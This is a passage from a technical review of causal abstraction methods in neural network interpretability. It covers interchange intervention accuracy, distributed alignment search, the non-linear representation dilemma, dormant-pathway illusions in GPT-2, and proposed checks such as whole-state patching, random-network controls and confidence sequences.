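| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | False |

Copying "both" from the last row into the third row turns off "first only", so the answer becomes False, as "either, but not both" predicts. Copying "first only" from the third row into the second leaves the answer True, as the other formula predicts. Every other swap also gives the predicted answer, so both formulas score 100%. Yet they describe successive stages of one computation, and a causal model with all the variables would include both.

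Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they give different algorithms or different locations, so they would call this pair incompatible. They deliberately exclude explanations that differ only in level of detail. It's unclear how many of the 159 assignments are harmless in this way.

XOR is also an unusually weak test. Apart from the noise the researchers added, it has only four inputs, which allows just 16 swaps for each variable. Harder tasks seem to allow fewer explanations. When the researchers trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, and didn't change significantly after that.

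This makes it hard to guess what happens in a large language model, which performs many tasks but has a lot of spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues looked at one bigger network, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits. The researchers argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale has to show why.

Whether the problem matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to control the tested behaviour can use any of the 159 assignments. The researchers compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions but describe different underlying quantities. But someone who wants to know which concepts a network has would get different answers from different explanations, and in these experiments preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow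 them to one.

Locating the variables in the network is a separate problem from choosing the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between two models under every matching intervention need not reveal where the low-level model represents each high-level variable. Constructive abstraction specifies a location for each variable, but the XOR counts show that several choices of location can pass.

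### One causal model, many networks

Many networks can also fit the same causal model. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses this to define equivalence: two interpretations are equivalent if, for a fixed network architecture, their causal models fit under exactly the same set of weight settings.

For example, every network that fits the both-equalities model of the same-or-different task also fits the left-equality model, but a network could compute only the left equality and fit only the left-equality model. So the two interpretations are not equivalent, and the left-equality model has more implementations. The paper calls this property "compression".

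Compressing an interpretation leaves fewer alternatives at its level of detail, but it makes equivalence harder to establish because far more networks implement the interpretation. If an interpretation is so detailed that only one setting of the weights fits it, equivalence is simple to check, because any equivalent interpretation must fit that same setting. The dispute over the clock and the pizza is partly about how much detail to include. The two networks look alike if the interpretation covers only placing numbers on circles and combining them, but different if it also includes a formula for the confidence assigned to each answer.

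### Why an unrestricted map can fit anything

DAS only allows alignment maps that rotate or reflect the activations, but the general definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this freedom, any algorithm for a task abstracts any network under five conditions:

1. **Countable inputs.** It is possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
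2. **No lost information.** Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. **Reachable answers.** From every layer, for each possible answer, there are some activations that would make the network give it.
4. **Enough room.** The network is wide and deep enough to give every variable its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. **Correct answers.** The network solves the task.

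Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly meets the second condition if its numbers have unlimited precision. The hand-built network from the first section loses information about its inputs, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and the first-input model still fails on it under any map.

The proof builds the alignment map one layer at a time. In a simplified version with two coordinates, each input has a number, and the map turns each activation vector into that number written twice, so input 7 becomes (7, 7). This is possible because the layer hasn't lost any information about the input. The first coordinate stands for the high-level variable.

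Now suppose input 7 is A, A, B, C and input 12 is A, B, C, C. Copying the variable from input 12 into input 7 produces (12, 7). No input gives this pair naturally, so nothing in the network determines which activations it should stand for. The researcher can choose:

- In the both-equalities model, copying *L* makes both equalities False, so the answer should be True. The researcher lets (12, 7) stand for activations that make the network answer True.
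- In the first-input model, copying V changes nothing because both inputs start with A, so the answer should stay False. The researcher lets (12, 7) stand for activations that make the network answer False.

The researcher does the same for every other mixed pair. There are infinitely many activation vectors for each answer, so the researcher can always pick an unused one and keep the map reversible. Both causal models then score 100% on the same network, each with its own map.

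The map now does all of the high-level computation, like a lookup table of precomputed answers. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer.

### Fitting a network that can't do the task

The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that training on a limited number of examples can find it. To test how well a learned map could do, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as alignment maps and compared them with rotations and with assignments to individual neurons.

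They first repeated the same-or-different experiment. With rotations, scores for the both-equalities and left-equality models fell in the third layer, as in the original DAS study. With the nonlinear maps, both models scored close to 100% in every layer. So the apparent finding that the early layers represent the equalities depended on the choice of map.

The first-input model stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, even though a perfect map should exist according to the theorem. The researchers checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activations, so the activations still contained the information. A map trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, but with the full training set it scored no higher than 55% on its training examples. The map was probably too small to learn such a complicated function.

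They then replaced the trained network with one with random weights. The most complex map still scored over 80% on the both-equalities model, well above chance.

The researchers also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, before and after training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The causal model has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. Only the two largest Pythia models learned the task.

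At every size, the nonlinear map achieved an IIA of 100% on a model with random weights, even though such a model can't do the task and the theorem covers only networks that can. This is possible because a swap between two different inputs creates a new mixture of codes, which the map can send to activations that give the right answer, regardless of the model's output for either input alone.

The fit was unexpectedly worse after training for the two smallest models. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' activations had become concentrated in a few directions, which made the information harder for the map to use.

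Rotations gave more sensible results. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. With a linear map, IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only once training was complete. With an eight-layer nonlinear map, IIA was nearly perfect throughout training. Simpler nonlinear maps also reached a perfect fit, but later in training.

### The dilemma

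If researchers allow only linear maps, they will miss any variable that the network encodes in another way, but if they allow any map, a perfect score is uninformative. Maps of intermediate complexity might work, though Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. Researchers faced the same problem with probes and never agreed on a solution.

Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear maps here because the maps' scores followed the model's accuracy, though they admit they can't support this intuition with a formal argument. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task.

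*Parasite Features* (2026) shows more directly why researchers should not rely on linearity alone. Some linear maps can link features with no causal connection and make them look like the variable a researcher is seeking. In one test, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. More expressive maps made such false findings more likely. The paper still recommends trying them on difficult tasks when simple maps fail, because a network may encode a real variable nonlinearly.

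It's hard to say how much researchers would lose by using only linear maps. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues say that no pretrained large language model is known to represent a causal variable nonlinearly. *Parasite Features* cites a growing number of studies suggesting that models' representations are more complex than the linear hypothesis allows. Both could be right, since finding a complex representation is easier than showing that it plays the role of a particular variable.

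### An old argument about rocks

Philosophers raised a version of this problem decades ago. According to a simple theory of computation, a physical system runs a program if its states match up with the program's states in the right order. But a rock goes through a long series of states as it warms and cools, and anyone can label those states with the steps of any program, so the theory implies that a rock runs every program. Hilary Putnam and John Searle made influential arguments of this kind in 1988 and 1992.

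The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the theory should be stricter, requiring the parts of the physical system to correspond to parts of the program's state and to affect one another in the same way. A rock would fail this test, because changing one part of it wouldn't have the effects that the program specifies. Causal abstraction has a similar requirement. Geiger and colleagues see the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument, because it shows that even this requirement isn't enough if there is no limit on the map.

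They accept the conclusion. Someone with the right map could set *L* to False in the network and get the predicted answer every time, and could change *L* without disturbing *R*. If implementing an algorithm just means that this kind of control is possible in principle, then a network implements every algorithm that the theorem covers.

But a true claim of this kind may explain very little. Geiger and colleagues give three reasons to want more from an explanation:

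- We see only a small sample of what a system does, and want to know what it will do in other cases.
- We may want to predict how it will change with further training.
- Most tasks are open-ended and only vaguely defined, so no list of examples covers them.

Their example is a child who can say whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child judges each pair and compares the results, they should also succeed with arrows in place of faces, provided they can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. This explanation makes a prediction about an untested case, while a lookup table built from shapes and faces makes no prediction about arrows.

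This reply doesn't require linear maps. Geiger and colleagues think linearity may be a reasonable restriction for some systems, because a map that suits how a system works is more likely to extend to new inputs. They expect the right restriction to vary between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

They also argue that the causal model with the best score isn't always the best explanation. Suppose a network gets one input wrong because it treats two different objects as the same. A causal model that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, unlike the ordinary both-equalities model. But under the model with the exception, the network's output is correct, so only the ordinary model lets us say that the network made a mistake about those objects.

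It would be a mistake to rely on bad maps being hard to find. Geiger and colleagues are too optimistic when they say in their reply that Sutter and colleagues found it strikingly difficult to learn the maps that the theorem guarantees, even with multi-layered reversible networks. That was true of the first-input model, but learned maps fitted almost perfectly for the other two models of the same-or-different task and for the untrained language models.

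### Predicting which answers will be wrong

If good causal explanations predict behaviour on new inputs, this should be measurable. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct will answer a question correctly. The researchers took causal models from earlier studies and located their variables in Llama using DAS on ordinary prompts. They then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the task but lowered Llama's accuracy.

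They proposed two methods. The first, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the variable from a new prompt still works in familiar ones:

1. Collect prompts that Llama answers correctly, to use as base inputs.
2. Run Llama on the new prompt and copy the variable's subspace into each of the base inputs.
3. Count how often the result is what the causal model predicts.

In the task with two names, for example, the variable records whether the answer is the first name or the second. If Llama answers a new prompt with the second name, copying the variable from that prompt into another should make Llama choose the second name there too. If this usually fails, Llama probably didn't reach its answer in the normal way, and the method predicts that the answer is wrong.

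The second method, value probing, takes less compute. It trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value from its subspace, using prompts that Llama answered correctly. On a new prompt, the classifier's confidence in the most likely value is the prediction. Low confidence suggests that the activations fall between the usual values or far from all of them.

The study compared these methods with two standard ones. One uses the probability Llama assigns to its own answer. The other trains a probe to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, usually from the activations at the last prompt token.

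There were five tasks: choosing between two names, checking whether a price is in a range, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction not to reveal any knowledge of Harry Potter. The score, AUC, is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Here are the scores for seven of the ten kinds of changed prompt:

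| Task and change | Llama's confidence | Probe on last token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, different currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Two names, Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| City's country, prompt in Japanese | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| City's country, examples all from one country | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
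| Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The confidence column shows the best of four versions for each row, so it is a strong baseline. Counterfactual simulation still did best on eight of the ten kinds of changed prompt. Value probing beat the best confidence score on only five.

On ordinary prompts, counterfactual simulation had no such advantage. The last-token probe did better on three of the five tasks, scoring 0.96 against 0.91 on prices, for example. Knowing the causal variables helped mainly when the prompts changed, as expected from Geiger and colleagues' argument.

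Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of right-or-wrong probe on the causal variables instead of the last token, which separates the effect of the variables from the effect of the method. On the changed prompts, this improved the probe's AUC in six of the ten conditions and made almost no difference in the other four. With Chinese names, the AUC rose from 0.61 to 0.81. So the features Llama uses to produce its answer seem to predict correctness more reliably in new cases than features that were only correlated with correct answers in the training examples.

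Another test used gradually harder prompts. Llama saw two example cities from one country and then had to name the country of a city in another. Its accuracy fell from 89% when the examples came from Vietnam to 72% when they came from Suriname. The AUC of its confidence fell from about 0.9 to between 0.5 and 0.74, depending on the version. In the version that checks the parsed answer, counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.92 and 0.95 for every country.

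These results suggest a way to choose between two alignments that IIA can't separate. Subspaces with higher IIA were generally better at predicting correct answers on ordinary prompts, but once IIA was close to 100%, raising it further didn't improve prediction. Some subspaces in early layers had high IIA but predicted poorly, probably because Llama computed their variables correctly even when it gave the wrong answer. Huang and colleagues recommend preferring the subspace that predicts better.

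A simple program could check Llama's answers directly on the tasks with names and prices, so those results are more useful for testing the causal models than for catching errors. For the exam questions, as for the science questions in MIB, the causal model covers only the multiple-choice format. The study also used only linear maps and didn't compare rival causal models of the same task. It therefore shows that causal variables can predict new behaviour, but doesn't rule out that a trivial alignment could too.

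### How new the inputs have to be

In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the maps worked on test examples they hadn't been trained on, even when the language model itself was untrained. Requiring only good predictions on new examples would therefore not rule out all trivial explanations.

The learned map did fail under a bigger change. Its IIA was low when the test sentences used a completely different set of names from the training sentences, which suggests that the map relied on particular names rather than a general way to compare them. In the Alpaca study, the rotation trained on a random network also failed when the prompts changed.

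Nobody has a rule for how large the change should be. If it's too small, a flexible map can pass by learning the patterns in its training data. If it's too large, a good explanation may fail because the network starts to do something else. For example, the positional model of entity binding described short lists reasonably well but long lists poorly.

A sufficiently powerful map could also learn the general rule by itself. If it learned to compare any two names, it would pass the test with new names even on an untrained language model, because the map would be doing the comparison. Repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network would reveal this, because the score would be just as high.

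That control wouldn't help to choose among the 159 explanations of the XOR network, because they all fit a network that had learned its task. New inputs wouldn't help either, since XOR has only four and the researchers had already used them all. Geiger and colleagues' suggestion about further training might do better, because two explanations that put the same variable in different neurons could predict different effects when the network is then trained on a related task. None of these studies tested that.

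## Whether a learned intervention reveals the network's own computation

Limiting the alignment map to rotations rules out lookup tables like the one in the theorem, but a swap can still produce the predicted answer through a pathway that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. DAS is especially prone to this problem because it searches for directions that change the output, regardless of why they change it.

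### The dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input, x, to its output. It has three hidden neurons:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third neuron does all the work. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is causally disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Here is what happens when the base input is 1 and the source input is 5:

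| What the swap copies | Hidden layer after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The first neuron differs by 4 between the two inputs, and the second is the same for both. A swap along the mixed direction splits this difference equally, adding 2 to each neuron. The second neuron now has a value it never has on a real input, and this raises the output by 4. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so the mixed direction would have an IIA of 100% even though it leaves out the only neuron that matters on real inputs.

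This can happen in transformers because many dimensions of their feed-forward layers have no effect on later computation. In GPT-2 Small, each feed-forward layer computes 3,072 hidden activations and then compresses them into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no later effect. Makelov and colleagues split a learned direction into the part that the compression ignores and the remainder, then repeat the swap along the remainder alone. If the original swap worked by feeding differences from the ignored part into a dormant one, most of its effect should disappear. They also swap the activations of the whole layer.

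They tried this on the sentences about Mary and John, using DAS to find a direction for the order of the names. The score is the percentage by which a swap reduces GPT-2's preference, in log odds, for the correct name. At 100%, GPT-2 no longer prefers either name on average.

| Site | Learned direction | Without the ignored part | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
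| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The first row closely resembles the tiny network. Copying the entire feed-forward layer made GPT-2 slightly more confident in its original answer, so the large effect of one direction in that layer is suspicious. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so the researchers instead removed the part that the three main name-copying heads ignore. They accept the residual-stream direction as faithful to GPT-2's computation, so they object only to some uses of DAS.

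They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, where a swap along one direction could make the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. ROME, a model-editing method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one feed-forward layer, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that the intervention stops working without the part of that direction that the network ignores. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where a model stores a fact.

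### Whether it is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the check would also reject the third neuron in the tiny network, even though everyone agrees that this neuron is the right answer. Removing the part that has no effect on the output changes the direction from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that a swap along this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the increase from swapping along the full direction.

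That figure depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length 1. If the remainder is rescaled to length 1, as a swap along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 and the third neuron passes the check. The mixed direction then passes too, because the network has only one output. The remainder of either direction is therefore a multiple of (0, 2, 1), and the two remainders are identical after rescaling. So this tiny network can't be used to test whether the check works.

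Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden layer would let the mixed direction serve as the third neuron. They argue that a real language model is different, because the rotation would have to mix activations from separate components, such as a feed-forward layer and the residual stream.

The GPT-2 result is also open to dispute. The swap in the feed-forward layer changed the answer only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find the variable at all. But the score measures the change in preference, which can be large even when the answer stays the same. If the probability of the correct name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, for example, the score is about 50%, although the correct name is still the more likely answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often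 contribute to one signal, so three components with an effect of this size could together change the answer.

The criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger. Each direction came from a single pair of facts, so it only had to turn one particular answer into another. Wu and colleagues point out that this fits a trivial causal model that returns the source's answer, and they say researchers should train DAS on many examples and test it on others. The experiment with names did test on new names and sentence templates.

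Wu and colleagues say that well-supported cases of this kind would be interesting evidence of "latent causal structure". That seems right for learning what someone could make the network do, but a direction that works only by activating a dormant pathway is misleading about which concepts the network uses. Both groups agree on where GPT-2 represents the position of the name. In Wu and colleagues' own run, DAS reached an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the feed-forward layer.

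### Activations the network never produces

An interchange intervention copies real activation values, but it can combine them in ways that never occur naturally. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that, with enough swaps, this happens for almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

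They also measured it for three methods: adding average differences (as in the binding-ID experiments), replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping with Boundless DAS. With each method, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two samples of natural activations were from each other. So unnatural activations are common even when the swaps have the predicted effect.

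These activations aren't always a problem. If later layers don't respond to the direction in which an activation is unusual, the output doesn't change. If they respond only to whether a value is positive or negative, it doesn't matter that a swap has paired a large positive value with one it doesn't normally occur with. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on what a researcher is claiming, because a change can leave the final answer the same and still alter the steps the researcher wants to describe.

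Their example of a harmful case is a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. It answers A if any of the three units in its last hidden layer is active. No natural input activates the third unit. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the B inputs changes the answer to A, as a researcher would predict, but only because it activates the third unit. When the researchers moved the altered activation back among the natural activations for class A, the effect disappeared.

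The damage can also go unnoticed. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. With the same edit, the network answers A when this number is below 0.75 and C when it is above 0.75. Without the edit, the network never answers C when the number is below 1. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would find that the intervention worked perfectly.

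They propose an extra term in the DAS loss that keeps altered activations close to natural ones:

1. Work out which values the high-level variables should have after the swap.
2. Collect natural activations from inputs that really have those values, and average them.
3. Penalise the swapped activation for its distance from this average and for pointing in a different direction.

In the Alpaca price experiment, a small weight on this term brought the activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In a simulated task with ten classes, a version of the term used on its own reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with IIA above 99% in both cases. The resulting alignment also worked better on classes absent from the training data, which is more useful than the smaller distance itself.

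However, the penalty discourages harmless and harmful departures alike, and Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell them apart. Even a small departure can activate a hidden pathway. The clearest gains come from simulated data, so it isn't known how much the penalty would help with a language model on a harder task.

### When a part does more than the whole

In the GPT-2 table, the direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the entire residual stream, which is odd because the stream contains everything in the direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that such results are common and come mostly from how DAS chooses directions.

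Their explanation starts with a linear approximation. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations at a site, and let w describe how strongly the output responds to a small change in each activation. If d is a direction of length 1, then

effect of copying the whole state = w · Δ

effect of copying along d = (w · d)(d · Δ)

If we split the activation space into perpendicular directions, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the effects of the other parts add up to a negative number.

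For example, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model, is given "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and has to choose between "great" and "terrible". The source input has a different adjective and verb. On a scale where replacing the whole input has an effect of 1, replacing only the DAS direction in the final state has an effect of about 3.0, so replacing the rest of that state must have an effect of about −2.0.

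The negative remainder can arise without a separate mechanism in the network. For example, if two activations have Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the input changes only the first activation, but the output responds equally to both. Copying either the whole state or just the first activation has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w is about (0.92, 0.38), and copying along it adds (0.85, 0.35), for an effect of 1.21. This changes the second activation by 0.35, although the real inputs never change it. Copying along the perpendicular direction cancels this change and has an effect of −0.21.

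If w is (0, 1) instead, the output doesn't depend on anything the input changes. Copying the whole state then has no effect, but copying along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5 through the dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues' illusion and an ordinary exaggerated effect can therefore come from the same geometry.

The size of the possible excess depends on the angle θ between Δ and w. When all pairs share the same w, the largest effect of any one direction, relative to the whole, is

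½ (1 + 1 / cos θ)

For tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the final state. The formula gives 3.3 for that angle. The angle can be measured before any training, and in most cases it predicted, to within a few per cent, the largest effect they could find.

### Changing only the objective

Standard DAS produces a large excess where one is possible, though other methods might not. This happens because its cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable, even after the effect exceeds what the source input itself would produce. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS from the same random starting directions with different objectives, using 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

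They first compared the objectives at the last token's final state. Everything that influences the answer passes through this state, so patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input, and this effect again counts as 1.

| Objective | What the objective rewards | Median effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, the standard choice | A higher probability for the source's answer | 1.64 to 3.00, depending on the model |
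| Squared error | The effect of replacing the input | Within 3% of 1 |
| CDAS | The source run's probabilities for every possible next token | 0.91 to 1.06, depending on the model |

CDAS, from Bao and colleagues, keeps the swap used in DAS but trains it to match the model's output distribution on the source input. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.7 on that input, DAS would still reward a swap that raised this to 0.99, while CDAS would penalise it. They argue that training for the highest probability makes interventions prone to overfitting. The table supports their concern, since changing the objective removed nearly all of the excess.

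Another possible explanation for the excess is that whole-state patching is too weak a reference, because it also copies features that push the answer the other way. For instance, CausalGym's number-agreement sentences change the subject's noun as well as its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz found about the same excess in pairs that changed only the number. Changing only the noun had almost no effect on average.

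The researchers tested 18,221 combinations of layer and position in six small models. Standard DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. In the movie review, copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 had an effect of 0.09, while copying the DAS direction there had an effect of 0.86. When the researchers held the later attention patterns fixed, the DAS effect fell to 0.09. The learned direction had worked mostly by increasing the model's attention to the verb, which the natural change in the verb's state did not do.

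CDAS helps less at these intermediate sites because it targets the source's final output, while one site normally contributes only part of the difference between the two outputs. At 4,630 sites, whole-state patching had no clearly positive effect, even in combination with another position. Standard DAS still had a significant effect beyond that of whole-state patching at 4,300 of these sites, and CDAS did at 3,720, though for standard DAS these effects were mostly small. The squared-error objective came close to whole-state patching only when its target was the effect of that particular site.

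### What this does to published scores

On CausalGym, the benchmark of grammatical tasks, DAS scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as much as whole-state patching at every model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that this lead is an excess rather than a sign that DAS found better places to intervene. They also found an error in the released code that swapped the base and source token positions and affected 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected it, the scores of linear probes and differences in averages rose to about the level of whole-state patching on those tasks. DAS still scored higher than every other method, but the published gaps between methods are unreliable.

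IIA is also vulnerable, though less obviously. At about half of the sites inside the network where DAS had an excess effect, DAS also changed the answer significantly more often than whole-state patching. This may explain why Sutter and colleagues sometimes found an IIA higher than the network's own accuracy. If both methods change every answer, the excess doesn't show up in IIA at all.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check with three steps:

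1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, alone or together with one other position in the layer, whichever gives the larger effect.
2. Divide the learned direction's effect by this figure. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If whole-state patching has no clear effect but the learned direction does, don't treat the result as evidence that the network uses the site.

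They also suggest repeating the swap with attention held fixed. These are their results for the movie review:

| Site | Whole state | DAS direction | DAS with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Final state | 1.00 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Second "I", layer 16 | About 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

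The network's own computation could explain only the effects in the first two rows. The check needs at most five patched runs per pair and works for directions from any method.

But this test measures only the size of an effect, not whether the direction represents the right variable. The mixed direction in the tiny copying network would pass, because it has exactly the same effect as the whole state. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated in GPT-2 would show an excess, despite good evidence that it represents the right variable.

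Whole-state patching is also a natural reference only when the swap should produce the source's answer, as in all of Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks. It is less useful when a causal model predicts an answer that neither input would give by itself. The same is true in RAVEL, where a swap should change a city's continent but not its language, so copying the whole state should fail.

### Random networks as a control

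A search can also succeed because the method would find something in any network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made very many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper reproduces the effect in a BERT model with random weights. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

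Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the weak correlations, but not every false finding. A method can produce a large effect in a network that has learned nothing, as the nonlinear maps fitted to untrained Pythia models show. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends repeating the whole analysis on a randomised network and checking whether the trained one gives a clearly better result.

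Besides randomising every weight, a researcher can reset a single block of layers, rotate the activations at random or use a checkpoint from partway through training. Each control addresses a different doubt, such as whether the representations of the individual words already contained the information. The paper calls passing such a test a low bar. A trained network can far outperform its random copy and still respond to a swap through a dormant pathway, so the comparison with whole-state patching is also necessary.

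### Systems with a known explanation

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a large language model, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation that scores well is right. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* by using ten simulated systems that people already understand, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, an old computer processor, and a transformer compiled from a known program. For each system, they wrote a correct high-level model and several broken ones, then compared more than thirty measures of how well a model fits the system.

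Intervention-based measures were best at separating correct models from broken ones. But IIA detected only two of six faults designed to be hard to see. It can miss errors in intermediate variables, and it doesn't test the parts of the system that the alignment map leaves out.

Méloux and colleagues propose a measure called Causal Abstraction Error, which detected all six faults. It sets several variables at once and compares the results in the two models. In some tests, it also puts random values into the unmapped parts, which should change nothing if the explanation correctly leaves those parts out. Without these extra tests, the measure missed two of the faults. The researchers chose the faults with the weaknesses of other measures in mind, so the perfect score is weaker evidence for their measure than it seems.

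Random values also bring back the problem of unnatural activations. In one experiment, they sometimes put the system into states it could not normally reach, which made the correct explanation look worse. The measure also takes the alignment map as given, so someone could still build a map complicated enough to pass.

About 30 interventions were enough to expose a wrong explanation in most of the systems. Rare errors take more tests to find, whatever the network's size. If an explanation fails on 1% of inputs, a researcher needs about 300 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. This is a serious limitation for safety, where the rare inputs may be the ones that matter.

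### How certain a score is

Researchers often report IIA as a single number after a few thousand swaps. They may have watched the score as it came in and stopped when it looked good. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for this, because its calculation is based on a number of swaps chosen in advance.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses confidence sequences instead. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every swap, with a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true score, so the researcher can stop at any time. The simplest version produces wider intervals. After 1,000 swaps, its interval extends about 9.5 percentage points either side of the estimate, compared with 4.3 for an interval with a fixed number of swaps. In Asiaee's experiments, a version that adapts to how much the results vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps to reach the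 same conclusion.

The guarantee covers only the kind of intervention the researcher specified. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, using swaps that copied a random selection of hidden units. One simplified version kept half of the 512 units in a layer. It agreed with the original network 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being included in the swap, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Reporting only one of these figures would be misleading.

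Searching many sites and reporting the best one also inflates the score. A simple correction is to divide the allowed chance of error by the number of sites, which widens every interval. None of this shows that the explanation is correct. Asiaee says the method certifies an estimate, not the mechanism behind it, so a learned map that fits an untrained network could also receive a certificate.

### What a credible result should report

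For a claim that a learned subspace is a variable the network uses, a reader should be able to find:

- the rival causal models, sites and subspace sizes that the researchers tried, including those that failed
- IIA on new inputs, given separately for pairs where the answer should change and pairs where it should not, with an interval that allows for the search and for early stopping
- the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, or the reason it isn't a suitable reference
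- the result of the same search on a randomised copy of the network
- how far the swapped activations are from natural ones, and whether the swap still works in other contexts
- what happens when the researchers disturb the parts of the network that the explanation treats as irrelevant

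## Testing vague and value-laden concepts

Most of the concepts in these tests have been easy to define, such as whether two objects match or which continent a city is in. To test whether an AI has a concept of harm or fairness, a researcher first has to define the concept, and an interchange test requires a very exact definition.

| What the test needs | Whether two objects match | Harm |
|---|---|---|
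| A list of values | True or False | Yes or no, a degree, or a separate value for each kind of harm |
| A rule linking the concept to an output | Answer True if the two comparisons agree | The model might refuse, give a warning or call the act bad |
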